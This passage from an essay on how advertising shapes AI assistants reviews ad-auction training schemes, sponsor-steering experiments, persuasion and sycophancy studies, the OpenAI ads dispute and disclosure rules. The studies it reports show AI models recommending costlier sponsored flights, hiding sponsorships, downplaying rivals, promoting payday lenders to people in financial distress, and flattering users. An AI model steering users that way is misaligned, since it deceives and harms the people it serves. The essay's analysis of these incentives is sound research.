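In *LLM-Auction* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a team from the Chinese shopping sites Taobao and Tmall goes further and makes the advertisers' bids part of the model's training. The model receives a user's question, some candidate ads and the bids, and writes several answers. A second model predicts how likely the user is to click on each ad in each answer. The reward for an answer is

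(bid × chance of a click, added up over all advertisers) − penalty for badly inserted ads

Training makes the model more likely to write the answer with the highest reward and less likely to write answers with much lower rewards. The developer then collects clicks on the new model's answers, updates the predictions and repeats the process. This resembles training on thumbs-up ratings, but uses clicks instead.

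Each advertiser pays its bid multiplied by its expected clicks, so the first part of the reward equals the platform's expected revenue. If a sponsor bids $5 a click, an answer that mentions its product plainly and has a 1 percent chance of a click is worth 5 cents. A gushing answer with a 2 percent chance is worth 10 cents, and training favors it unless the penalties offset the extra 5 cents.

The design accounts for the user's interest through two penalties, one for breaking rules about how ads should appear and one for moving too far from the original model. These help keep the answer readable and useful, but they don't measure whether the user should have bought the product, so a purchase the user regrets counts as much as a good one. The system has run only in a simulation where language models played the users.

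In *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose selling influence over the model's internal activity instead. They identify units in the network that make the model more likely to name a particular brand, and let advertisers pay to amplify them. The more units an advertiser buys, the more strongly the model recommends its brand. The platform sets prices to maximize its revenue plus a score for the quality of the answer. That score represents the user's interests, but the platform chooses how much weight to give it. The score also comes from a language model that judges whether the answer is helpful and coherent, not whether the product is worth buying.

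Counting the user's satisfaction equally with the advertiser's gain doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user asking for a spicy meal at a food court. With weak sponsorship, the assistant names a Thai restaurant and a Sichuan one. With strong sponsorship, it calls the Thai restaurant the best choice and warns that the user will regret skipping it. The platform picks the strength that gives the highest total value to the advertisers and the user.

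Suppose a mild answer is worth 2 to a sponsoring restaurant and 5 to the user, while a pushy one is worth 6 to the restaurant and 2 to the user. The pushy answer has the higher total value, 8 to 7, although the user is worse off. *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026) adds a filter that excludes ads that lower total welfare. Under its rule, a less relevant ad has to be worth more to the advertiser to qualify, so an advertiser with enough to gain could still get a poorly matched ad through.

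A developer that checked only its model's general quality could miss the effects of sponsorship. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a chatbot to include ads in its answers lowered its performance on certain benchmarks by only about 2 percent.

### What models do when told to favor a sponsor

A company can steer its users by adding a sentence to the model's standing instructions, without an auction or special training. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 models, each playing a travel assistant for a booking site with a few sponsoring airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favor the sponsors. When the user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a comparable unsponsored one at roughly half the price. The researchers chose the sponsors at random and ran 100 trials for each combination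 of model, reasoning level and type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in 88 percent of trials, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The table gives results for five of the models, all released in 2025. The last column covers only trials in the second test where the model mentioned the sponsored flight.

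| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

A model can resist a sponsor's influence and still not disclose the sponsorship. Claude recommended the expensive flight least often of the five and almost never described a sponsored flight more favorably than the one the user had asked for, but it hardly ever disclosed the sponsorship. On average, the models failed to disclose it 65 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about the flights, and most of the newer models rarely left out the price, so a user who read the answer carefully could usually have spotted the bad deal.

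The models recommended the expensive flight to 64 percent of users who seemed well off and 49 percent of those who seemed poor. This difference may serve users' interests, since the extra cost matters less to a rich traveler. A company trying to charge each customer as much as they would tolerate would also want it.

Instructions to put the customer first worked for many models but not all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time, even when told to consider only the customer's interests. A company that wanted to protect its users would have to test each model, because the same instruction can have opposite effects on different models.

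In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI ones, running each test 100 times per model. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, ranging from 17 to 81 percent. The general finding therefore holds up, but the exact percentages are sensitive to how the test is set up. In the team's first attempt, a setting cut off the judging model's replies, and the measured rate was 4.7 percent instead of the expected 65 or so.

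Asking first for a neutral comparison table was also a simple defense. When the user did this, the rate fell to 1 percent for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. A table puts the two prices next to each other, which makes the expensive flight hard to recommend. It would presumably help less with products whose faults are hard to show side by side.

A comparison table also doesn't help someone who shouldn't buy any of the products. In another test, the models had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make small loans at very high interest, and the user said they were in financial distress. GPT-5.1 recommended the lenders in 71 percent of Wu and colleagues' trials. Maier and colleagues reported promotion in all 200 trials with the two OpenAI models and in 958 of 1,000 with the other models. However, they counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase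 such as "payday loan", so a warning could be counted as promotion. They checked only 30 replies by hand, too few to support their estimate that such errors affected less than 2 percent of the count.

Both teams wrote the sponsor's instructions themselves, so their results don't show that any company gives its model such instructions. To study real products, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) collected answers to 117 real shopping questions from sources that included the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. Even if such answers consistently favored one brand, that wouldn't prove the brand had paid the developer. Qiu and Mei point out that sellers can also influence recommendations by rewriting their product descriptions.

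### What people notice and choose

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the effect on people. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500, a fifth of which had been randomly designated as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. The rest talked to a chatbot using one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

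Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they suspected of being promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The table shows the average score.

| Version | Participants | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 402 | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 403 | 26.8% | 3.6% |
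| Chatbot told to persuade | 404 | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 400 | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 403 | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first had little effect, with or without a chatbot. The large increase came when the chatbot argued for them. This suggests that the promise to keep ads out of the answer matters more than where on the screen the ads appear. The labels reduced persuasion by less than 6 points, a difference that could be due to chance. They marked the sponsored books but barely changed the chatbot's arguments.

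The model persuaded people to choose sponsored books partly by playing down the others. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and it attached more caveats to the rest. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model played down the alternatives more. A rule against false or exaggerated claims about a sponsor's product would not cover this, because a short, unenthusiastic description of a rival can be accurate.

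The five models were about equally persuasive, whereas the 23 models in Wu and colleagues' flight test varied widely in how often they favored the sponsor. The two studies used partly different models, but a likely reason for the difference is that the bookstore chatbot had a direct instruction to persuade and wasn't promoting an obviously bad deal. Models seem to promote sponsors less when the instruction is loose and the harm to the user is plain.

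Whether people were worse off is less clear. After choosing, they could keep the book or take $1. Between 30 and 39 percent of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups, so people valued the books they had been talked into about as much as others valued theirs. When they learned which books were sponsored and could choose again, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group.

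The dollar test also shows that participants had little at stake. The average book in the catalog cost $7.40, yet most people preferred $1 in cash. Many evidently didn't care much which book they got, and nobody was spending their own money. The effect would probably be smaller for a laptop or a mortgage. But a real advertiser would target people likely to want its product, which could make persuasion more effective than it was for books chosen at random.

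### Political persuasion as a limit on the effect

The best evidence from longer use concerns politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation. On the underlying attitude scale, the covert effect was about a tenth as large as the open one.

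Models can persuade people who stay and listen. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. AI moved people's views on British policy questions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, while elite debaters moved them by about 8. It also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

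The AI's advantage came largely from writing more, with replies that averaged 294 words to the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A covert persuader can't easily use this advantage, because people notice a long argument they didn't ask for. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that the persuasive power seen in studies has not appeared in the real world.

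These findings are a reason to doubt that a chatbot could covertly change what people want over months of unrelated conversation, but they are weaker evidence about selling. Shoppers ask a chatbot to choose a product, which most people don't do with their politics, so it doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. Many shoppers also have no firm opinion to overcome. In the bookstore experiment, people chose sponsored books 18 percentage points more often with the chatbot that hid its intent than with the search page. That effect came from a single session and was far larger than the covert political chatbot's effect over eight weeks.

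Warnings may also work differently in politics. In two studies with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a brief general warning about AI persuasion gave some protection. The bookstore warning had no clear effect, perhaps because people defend a political view more readily than a vague preference for one novel over another.

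A persuasive effect too small to matter in politics can still be worth money to a sponsor. If a million people ask a model for help choosing a product, and a sponsor earns $10 per sale, moving 1 percent of them from a rival's product earns the sponsor $100,000. But buyers have protections that voters lack, since they can compare prices, read reviews and often return what they bought.

### A paid recommendation compared with a paid order

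A broker paid to route orders and an assistant paid to recommend products have the same basic conflict of interest. A third party pays each to direct the business of someone who trusts them, and that person can't see what would have happened without the payment. But a broker's customer has already decided what to buy, so payment for order flow (PFOF) can affect only the price. Even in the SEC's case against Robinhood, the average loss on orders of more than 2,000 shares was only a little over $23. In the flight test, as Maier and colleagues describe it, a traveler who followed the sponsored advice would have paid $500 to $1,000 more. A paid recommendation can also change what someone buys, so it is more like a trading app that suggests options contracts to someone who came to buy shares.

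A sponsor's influence on an assistant's advice is also harder to check than a broker's pricing. Anyone with the data can compare a broker's price with the best public quote at that moment. Advice has no public benchmark, so an auditor has to ask the assistant the same question with and without the sponsor, which requires access that outsiders rarely have.

Equal payments would remove part of the conflict of interest, as they do when every wholesaler pays a broker the same rate. If every hotel paid an assistant's developer the same percentage, the developer would have no reason to favor a particular hotel, but it would still earn more from expensive rooms and from trips that people would not otherwise have taken.

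Sometimes the sponsored product is also the best choice, and the payment doesn't harm the user. In the earlier hotel example, 30 of the 50 travelers who got the sponsored recommendation would have gotten it anyway, so the payment changed the answer for only 20. Similarly, 22 percent of people chose a sponsored book from the search page, so more than a third of the 61 percent who chose one with the persuasive chatbot would probably have done so without it. Counting sponsored recommendations therefore overstates steering. Wu and colleagues and Salvi and colleagues avoided this problem by picking sponsors at random, so that sponsored products were no better than their rivals on average.

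Suspicion of sponsors can also hurt people when the sponsored product is the right one. Some of the people who gave up their book after learning that it was sponsored might have enjoyed it.

An assistant can also influence which product looks best by choosing what to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this with simulated shoppers. An assistant sponsored by a laptop maker might ask how much the user cares about the screen, where the sponsor's laptop is excellent, and never mention battery life, where it is poor. The sponsored laptop would then best match everything the user had said. An auditor who compared only the final recommendations for the same stated preferences would find no steering.

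## Whether the funding is the cause

OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, more than nine months before ChatGPT showed its first ad. The company may already have been thinking about ads, but it had no ad revenue to protect. Something else led to the release, and the same thing could explain much of the behavior that critics now blame on ads.

The argument's third premise is that a developer will pursue engagement because competition, reputation and law are too weak to stop it. But at OpenAI, competition seems to have been one of the motives for pursuing engagement.

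### Other reasons to seek engagement

On December 2, 2025, OpenAI declared a "code red" and put its staff to work on improving ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, the directive postponed advertising, along with AI agents for shopping and health. That month Altman also asked staff to make better use of users' clicks, so OpenAI was relying more on users' approval just as it put ads off. It may have wanted a larger audience to sell ads to later, since ads began only two months afterward. But OpenAI was also losing ground to Google, and would have had reason to do the same even if it never planned to sell ads.

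Investors add to this pressure when they judge a company by its number of users. OpenAI's goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of 2025 would have appealed to both investors and future advertisers, so it isn't evidence that either group mattered more.

A subscription business also needs people to come back. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derived its list of manipulative chatbot behaviors mainly from the incentives of subscription businesses, and the list includes fostering a false sense of friendship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) attributes the spread of attention-seeking designs online to advertising, but it also describes companion apps, which depend mostly on payments from users, as eager to encourage engagement. Some of these apps limit how much people can talk, which gives devoted users a reason to pay.

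Training on human preferences can make a model flatter users however its developer is funded. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models from seven developers, including Anthropic's ad-free Claude, and found that they were often sycophantic. Instructing the models to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them more likely to give cold replies. About half of these new failures were severe. A developer might therefore leave some flattery in a model to avoid hurting people, whatever the effect on revenue.

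Users may also want flattery, though perhaps only up to a point. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on matters such as investing and sharing money. Before some decisions, participants talked to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. Participants found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again.

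Ibrahim and colleagues, however, found that a little over half of people preferred a sycophantic chatbot to a neutral or a challenging one. The two results are consistent if people like a moderate amount of validation and today's models already provide it. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models from eight companies. Their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and newer models were not clearly more sycophantic than older ones. A developer may therefore gain little from making its model much more flattering, but could lose users by making it much less so, regardless of how it earns its money.

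### Comparing developers, plans and dates

With enough developers to observe, researchers could tell these explanations apart, because they predict different patterns.

| Explanation | Where engagement-seeking should be strongest |
|---|---|
| Ad revenue | At developers that sell ads, increasingly as the ads grow, and in conversations about shopping |
| Competition for users | At any developer that is losing ground to a rival |
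| Investors | At companies that need to raise money and have little profit to show |
| Subscription renewals | On paid plans and in companion apps |
| Training on preferences | In every model that learns from people's approval, whoever funds it |
| Users' demand | Wherever people try several models and stay with the flattering one |

Comparisons between developers have so far given little support to the ad explanation. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models from six companies for behavior that encourages attachment, dependence or needlessly long conversations. It used real messages to ChatGPT, along with rewritten versions, and checked the replies against nine rules, including bans on unsolicited flattery and on "engagement hooks" that prolong a conversation beyond what the user asked for.

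Grok-4.7, whose maker also owns the ad-funded network X, broke the rules in 13.8 percent of checks, compared with 19.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 28.6 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If ads were the main cause, Claude should have done best. Over the previous 19 months, Grok's rate had also fallen from 67.3 percent, even though Musk announced plans during that time to put ads in its answers.

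These figures are only a rough test of the ad explanation, because most of the nine rules have no obvious connection with ads. For example, one of the rules that models broke most often requires them to disclose that they are AI when a user treats them as a person. The researchers also tested the models directly rather than through consumer apps, where companies can give them different instructions.

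For the older *DarkBench* paper, Kran and colleagues wrote prompts designed to bring out manipulative behavior. A model from Meta, which depends on advertising, tried to foster a false friendship in 97 percent of the relevant tests, compared with 41 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, which is ad-free. That gap fits the ad explanation, but Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus did so in 84 percent. The two Anthropic models therefore differed by 43 percentage points with no change in who pays for them.

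Nobody appears to have published a test of whether free users get more flattering or clingy answers than subscribers, and the results would be hard to interpret. If both plans use the same model, the test would find no difference even if ads had made the model worse for everyone. If the free plan uses a smaller model, that model may do worse because it is less capable. Among the Qwen models that Huang and colleagues tested, one with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) broke the rules in 65.1 percent of checks, and one with 32 billion did so in 54.9 percent.

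ChatGPT's free plan could provide a better comparison, because it has let users refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages. Users who accept ads and users who refuse them presumably get the same model. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, and the lower message limit would itself reduce use.

There also seems to be no study of one assistant's behavior before and after it introduced ads. The *EUDAIMONIA* results give a hint, because they overlap with a period when ChatGPT's ad business grew about tenfold, from late March to the end of August 2026. During roughly that period, OpenAI's rate of violations fell from 27.2 percent for GPT-5.5 in April to 19.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra in September. The rate for Claude Opus models barely changed, from 30.8 percent in February to 28.6 percent in September. OpenAI's models might have improved even more without ads, but these results show no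 sign that ads made them worse.

The gradual spread of ads across countries offers another possible test. OpenAI introduced them in the United States in February and in Britain, Brazil, Japan and other countries in August. Comparing these countries could show how seeing ads affects use. People might use the assistant less, since *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that intrusive ads reduce engagement. But this comparison would miss any change OpenAI made to a model that users everywhere share. To detect that, researchers would need several assistants' answers to the same questions from before and after one of them adopted ads.

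The existing comparisons can't rule out a modest effect of ads, but they make it unlikely that ads explain most of the flattery and clinging in today's models.

### The dispute over ads in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned on February 9, 2026, the day the ad test began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) summarizes her essay explaining why. Hitzig doesn't object to ads as such, but she fears they could turn what people have told ChatGPT about illness, relationships and God into a means of manipulating them. People confided these things, she says, because they believed ChatGPT had no ulterior motive. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but later ones to break them, because the revenue would give the company strong reasons to do so. She sees a precedent in Facebook, which once promised users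 control over their data and a vote on its policies.

The record of past conversations may matter less for now than Hitzig feared. OpenAI said in February that it would use past chats as well as the current one to choose ads. But in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in August that OpenAI used the current topic and not past chats or memories. The two accounts may describe different settings, and OpenAI could change its approach.

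Hitzig's prediction about later ads is harder to dismiss because OpenAI has already reversed its position on advertising once. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman had called ads a "last resort" two years earlier. But The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* includes the complaint that OpenAI was already optimizing for engagement and making ChatGPT more flattering despite internal warnings, which suggests that ads aren't the cause. If the complaint is right, removing ads wouldn't be enough to stop this, though keeping them could make it harder to stop.

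One alternative Hitzig proposes is to use profits from some customers to pay for others' free service. At the latest run rate, replacing the ad income would take about 6 percent of OpenAI's revenue, a modest share, though unwelcome to a company that is spending more than it takes in. Dropping ads would be much harder in 2030 than now if they bring in as much as OpenAI hopes.

Academic critics also expect the ads to become more intrusive. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the possibility of ads inside ChatGPT's answers. It describes ChatGPT's ads as an example of what the activist Cory Doctorow calls "enshittification", in which a platform attracts users, then favors its business customers and finally exploits its users. A company can do this only if its users find it hard to leave. Switching chatbots is still fairly easy, but may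 become harder as assistants accumulate memories of their users.

OpenAI argues that ads give more people access to capable AI, and says it puts users' trust ahead of revenue. The point about access is reasonable but doesn't answer Hitzig, who agrees that a free service needs funding and asks whether the money has to come from ads.

Trust does have commercial value. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, in which 27 percent said ads would make them less willing to use personalization. It also cites an experiment in which labeling a product as an ad lowered people's trust in the AI, even when they had asked for that product. This second finding both supports and weakens OpenAI's argument, because a company can lose trust by labeling an ad honestly that it would keep by hiding the influence. A company's need for trust protects users only from things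 they notice. It may also protect them less as they get used to ads, because in the model by Zhang and colleagues, a service shows more ads when its users mind them less.

Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* explains why the company refuses ads. If someone mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would look for the cause, while one with ads might also look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads beside the answer would reward time spent and return visits, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It expects ad incentives to grow once a company's revenue targets depend on ads. It warns that developers don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model affect its behavior, so adding ads could have unpredictable results.

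That last point is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence of harm. The argument about time spent applies better to ads sold by the view than to ads sold by the click, and a company that sells subscriptions also cares about return visits. Anthropic also sells businesses metered access to its models, which ties its income to use more directly than ads do. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of conversations about personal guidance without any advertiser's influence, so refusing ads is not enough to prevent flattery.

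Anthropic has a commercial interest in this dispute, since it advertises the contrast with OpenAI. Its commitment isn't permanent, and it says only that it would be open about its reasons if it had to reconsider. It also wants Claude to buy and book things for users who ask. If Anthropic ever took a commission on those purchases, it would have much the same conflict of interest as a company with sponsors.

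### Where the brokerage comparison holds and where it breaks

Brokerage is a useful guide to how a company's income can influence what it promotes, whether options or shopping. It also shows how easy it is to mistake customers' habits for the product's effect. In one experiment, people's choice of app accounted for 70 percent of the difference in trading. Many heavy users of companion apps may likewise have come looking for long conversations.

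The comparison works less well for the length of conversations, because each extra message costs money to answer. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, estimates that a click on a ChatGPT ad would be worth about $0.26 to an advertiser that wanted the same return it gets from Google. One known account paid $1.72 a click. At the click rate of 0.91 percent given earlier, that is about 1.6 cents a view, while $0.26 a click is about a quarter of a cent a view.

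The earlier example assumed that one in ten answers about shopping carries an ad and that each answer costs 0.2 cents. At $1.72 a click, an extra message would earn the developer 0.16 cents, slightly less than it costs. At $0.26, it would earn only 0.02 cents. So if advertisers stop paying such high prices, OpenAI will have less reason to prolong conversations and more reason to increase the chance that each click ends in a purchase.

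Harm from an AI assistant is also harder to express in money than a trading loss, and there is no common unit for comparing the damage from flattery with the value of free advice.

Counting flattering answers doesn't solve this problem, because a flattering answer can also contain useful information. In the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the user was already inclined to do. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their initial inclination on average, and their answers became slightly more accurate in tasks that had a right answer. Of the 249 experts the researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they were leaning. The participants were making choices from economics experiments, though, and a chatbot may do more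 harm when a user tells it one side of a family quarrel.

A chatbot can also adapt to each person, as the 2024 experiment with simulated users showed, while Robinhood's price alerts work the same way for everyone who owns the stock. Averages worked fairly well for researchers studying brokerage, but they could miss harm to a small group of chatbot users.

Brokers owe their customers best execution, but AI companies have no general duty to seek the most favorable answer for their users. Such a duty would be harder to enforce than the brokers' duty because there is no public benchmark for advice.

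### Two identical assistants

Two hypothetical companies start with the same model, number of users and costs. Advertisers pay the first company for every minute that people spend with its assistant, while the second company charges its users a flat monthly fee.

Suppose each user sends a message every two minutes, each answer costs 0.2 cents, and advertisers pay 0.3 cents a minute. If users stay five minutes longer each day, the first company earns another 1.5 cents per user and spends another 0.5 cents. With 100 million users, its profit rises by $1 million a day. The same five minutes would cost the second company $500,000 a day and bring in no direct revenue.

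The first company would probably begin with cheap changes that add minutes. It could end each answer with a question. If voice didn't cost much more to run, it could also make voice the default, since people talked for longer with voice in the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Later, the company might search its logs for whatever comes before long conversations. The chat records in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* suggest that it would find expressions of romantic interest. This is only a correlation, but if the company can run live tests, it could soon learn whether a more romantic assistant keeps people talking.

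The second company would first reduce what it spends on its heaviest users, perhaps with a message limit, shorter answers or a cheaper model for easy questions. Many users would welcome shorter answers, but some would get too little help with hard problems. The company would then try to prevent cancellations, which it could do by improving the assistant or by making it hard for people to move their saved memories to a competitor.

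Neither company would have much financial reason to remove flattery that users like. A flattering answer costs about as much to produce as a candid one, and it could bring the first company more minutes and the second more renewals. The difference in funding would therefore probably affect how long conversations last before it affected how honest they are. If advertisers paid the first company by the click, as many of ChatGPT's do, the company would care less about minutes and would more likely start by changing how the assistant talks about things for sale.

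## Rules and promises meant to weaken the incentive

A government could ban advertisers from funding AI assistants. It could also allow the funding but require companies to disclose it, accept a duty to their users, or drop certain features. Regulators have tried or proposed each of these rules for stockbrokers, and AI companies and brokerages have also made promises of their own.

| Remedy | Premise it attacks | In brokerage | For AI assistants |
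|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Competition and reputation are too weak to restrain the company | Reports on where brokers send orders | Labels on sponsored answers |
| Duty to the customer | The law is too weak to restrain it | UK Consumer Duty, Massachusetts's fiduciary rule | A proposed duty of loyalty |
| Ban on the payment | Someone pays the company more when users do more | UK and EU bans on payment for order flow | Bans on ads to minors |
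| Limits on features | The company can raise use by changing the product | A US proposal of 2023, since withdrawn | State laws on companion chatbots |
| Voluntary promises | Reputation is too weak to restrain it | Robinhood's web pages about its income | Ad-free plans, published principles, outside audits |

### Disclosure

For more than two decades, US brokers have had to publish quarterly reports on where they send orders and what they receive for them. These reports did little for Robinhood's customers while its website left out payment for order flow (PFOF). They also left out the prices customers got, so Schwarz, Barber and colleagues had to place 85,000 orders to compare prices. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted to make large brokers publish data on execution quality, as trading firms already did. Better data may not help much if nobody acts on it, since about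 two-thirds of brokers hardly responded when some wholesalers gave persistently worse prices.

In late August 2026, Representative Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island introduced the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would apply to chatbots and AI search tools with more than 50,000 monthly users. They would have to disclose when a commercial arrangement had influenced an answer, including by leaving a brand out, and when a third party had paid for or supplied the model's instructions or training data. The notice would have to be visible without scrolling and stay with the conversation if the user saved or shared it. Users could also ask whether any answer they had received was subject to such an arrangement, and the company could not instruct the model to deny it.

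*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, 2026) justifies the bill partly by citing a study in which almost all models favored sponsored flights over cheaper ones. The study is probably the test by Wu and colleagues. The models in that test usually failed to disclose the sponsorship, so the bill addresses a real problem.

However, disclosure may not change what people buy. In the bookstore experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no clear effect on how many people chose a sponsored book. Users can learn from a label that somebody paid, but not what the assistant would have recommended without the payment.

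The bill's penalties might weaken the incentive more than its labels would. An injured user could sue for actual losses or up to $1,000 per violation, whichever was greater, and a court could award up to three times that amount if the violation was deliberate. If an undisclosed sponsorship earned the company 5 cents per answer, even a 1 in 20,000 chance of paying $1,000 would cancel the gain. But users would first have to discover the sponsorship. The bill would require each company to keep an up-to-date registry of the deals that influence its answers. The registry would be good evidence in court, but the company wouldn't have to publish it.

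The bill also defines a commercial arrangement as one that influences the content of an answer. If OpenAI's ads don't affect ChatGPT's answers, as the company promises, they would largely fall outside the bill. A company that wrongly believed its ads had no influence might leave them out of its registry in good faith. The bill is aimed at answers that promote a specific product or company, so it would probably not cover a model that had learned to make people want a new laptop of any brand because clicks on laptop ads pay well.

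### A duty to the customer

A legal duty can cover practices that no rule names. The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, requires financial firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial goals. A regulator can apply it to prize draws without a separate rule about them.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later reviewed 12 trading apps to help firms understand their existing obligations. It found that all the firms behind them knew they needed to use features such as notifications responsibly. Some did too little to check whether customers understood high-risk investments, and some may have needed to reconsider whether their prices were good value. But the FCA acknowledged that its research had not directly linked app features to financial losses. It urged firms to consider the findings and did not tell them to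 remove any feature. A duty to avoid foreseeable harm is hard to enforce against a feature when the evidence that it causes harm is this uncertain.

Massachusetts went further in 2020 by requiring brokers to act as fiduciaries, who must put the customer's interests ahead of their own when giving advice or recommendations. That December, the state's securities regulator brought the first case under the rule, alleging that Robinhood had used game-like features to push inexperienced customers into frequent trading. Robinhood argued that the regulator had no power to make the rule. A trial judge agreed in 2022, but the state's highest court upheld the rule in August 2023.

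Robinhood settled in January 2024, paying $7.5 million to resolve this case and another about a data breach, and agreed to change how it used such features. The court had ruled only on whether the regulator could make the rule, not on whether confetti or notifications had broken it, so the claims about Robinhood's app remain allegations. Robinhood had already dropped the confetti in March 2021, three months after the complaint, so the publicity may have had as much effect as the rule.

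US federal rules require brokers to act in a customer's best interest when they recommend a trade, but whether an alert or a list of popular stocks counts as a recommendation is disputed. Tierney (2023), a law professor, argues in *Prepared remarks of James Fallows Tierney* that some of these features can count. He compares them to "churning", an old offense in which a broker trades excessively in a client's account to earn commissions. An app that prompts people to overtrade gets them to churn their own accounts. But churning rules have traditionally not applied when customers make their own decisions, and US securities law generally lets people speculate as much as they like.

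Lange's proposed duty of loyalty would do something similar for AI. An assistant could breach it by steering a user toward a sponsor, even without provable harm to the user, which avoids the FCA's difficulty. The duty could also cover subtler influence, such as questions chosen to favor the sponsor's product. The equivalent of churning would be a pattern of follow-up questions that the developer has no good reason to think helps the user.

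Such a duty would be easiest to apply to purchases, where someone can compare the sponsored answer with an unsponsored one, and much harder to apply to flattery. If a user asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their brother, two advisers with no conflict of interest might disagree about the most loyal answer. A court could more easily judge how the developer made its decisions, for instance whether it released a model because the model brought in more daily users, even though its own staff had found it sycophantic.

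### Banning the payment

In 2012 Britain's financial regulator told brokers that payment for order flow (PFOF) was incompatible with its rules on conflicts of interest. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reported in 2016 that the share of retail-sized trades carried out at the best quoted price rose from about 65 percent to over 90 percent after the change. The association was a critic of PFOF, and its study compared prices before and after the change, so other market developments could have contributed. The result is encouraging about prices but doesn't show whether people traded less.

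Commission-free apps such as Trading 212 and Freetrade started in Britain several years after it banned PFOF. This counts against the strong form of the usual objection to a ban, that it would bring back commissions and shut out people with little money. The FCA's review found that trading apps earn money from subscriptions, interest on customers' cash and transaction fees. Some customers may still pay more than they would with PFOF, for example when a broker charges them for converting pounds to dollars.

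The ban didn't remove the incentive to encourage trading, either. The FCA's study of feature-heavy apps covered trades made about a decade after the ban, and the apps with the most features also sold crypto and contracts for difference. Brokers can earn more from these products when customers trade more, even without PFOF. The argument's first premise can therefore still hold after a ban on one payment if the company finds another source of revenue that grows with volume.

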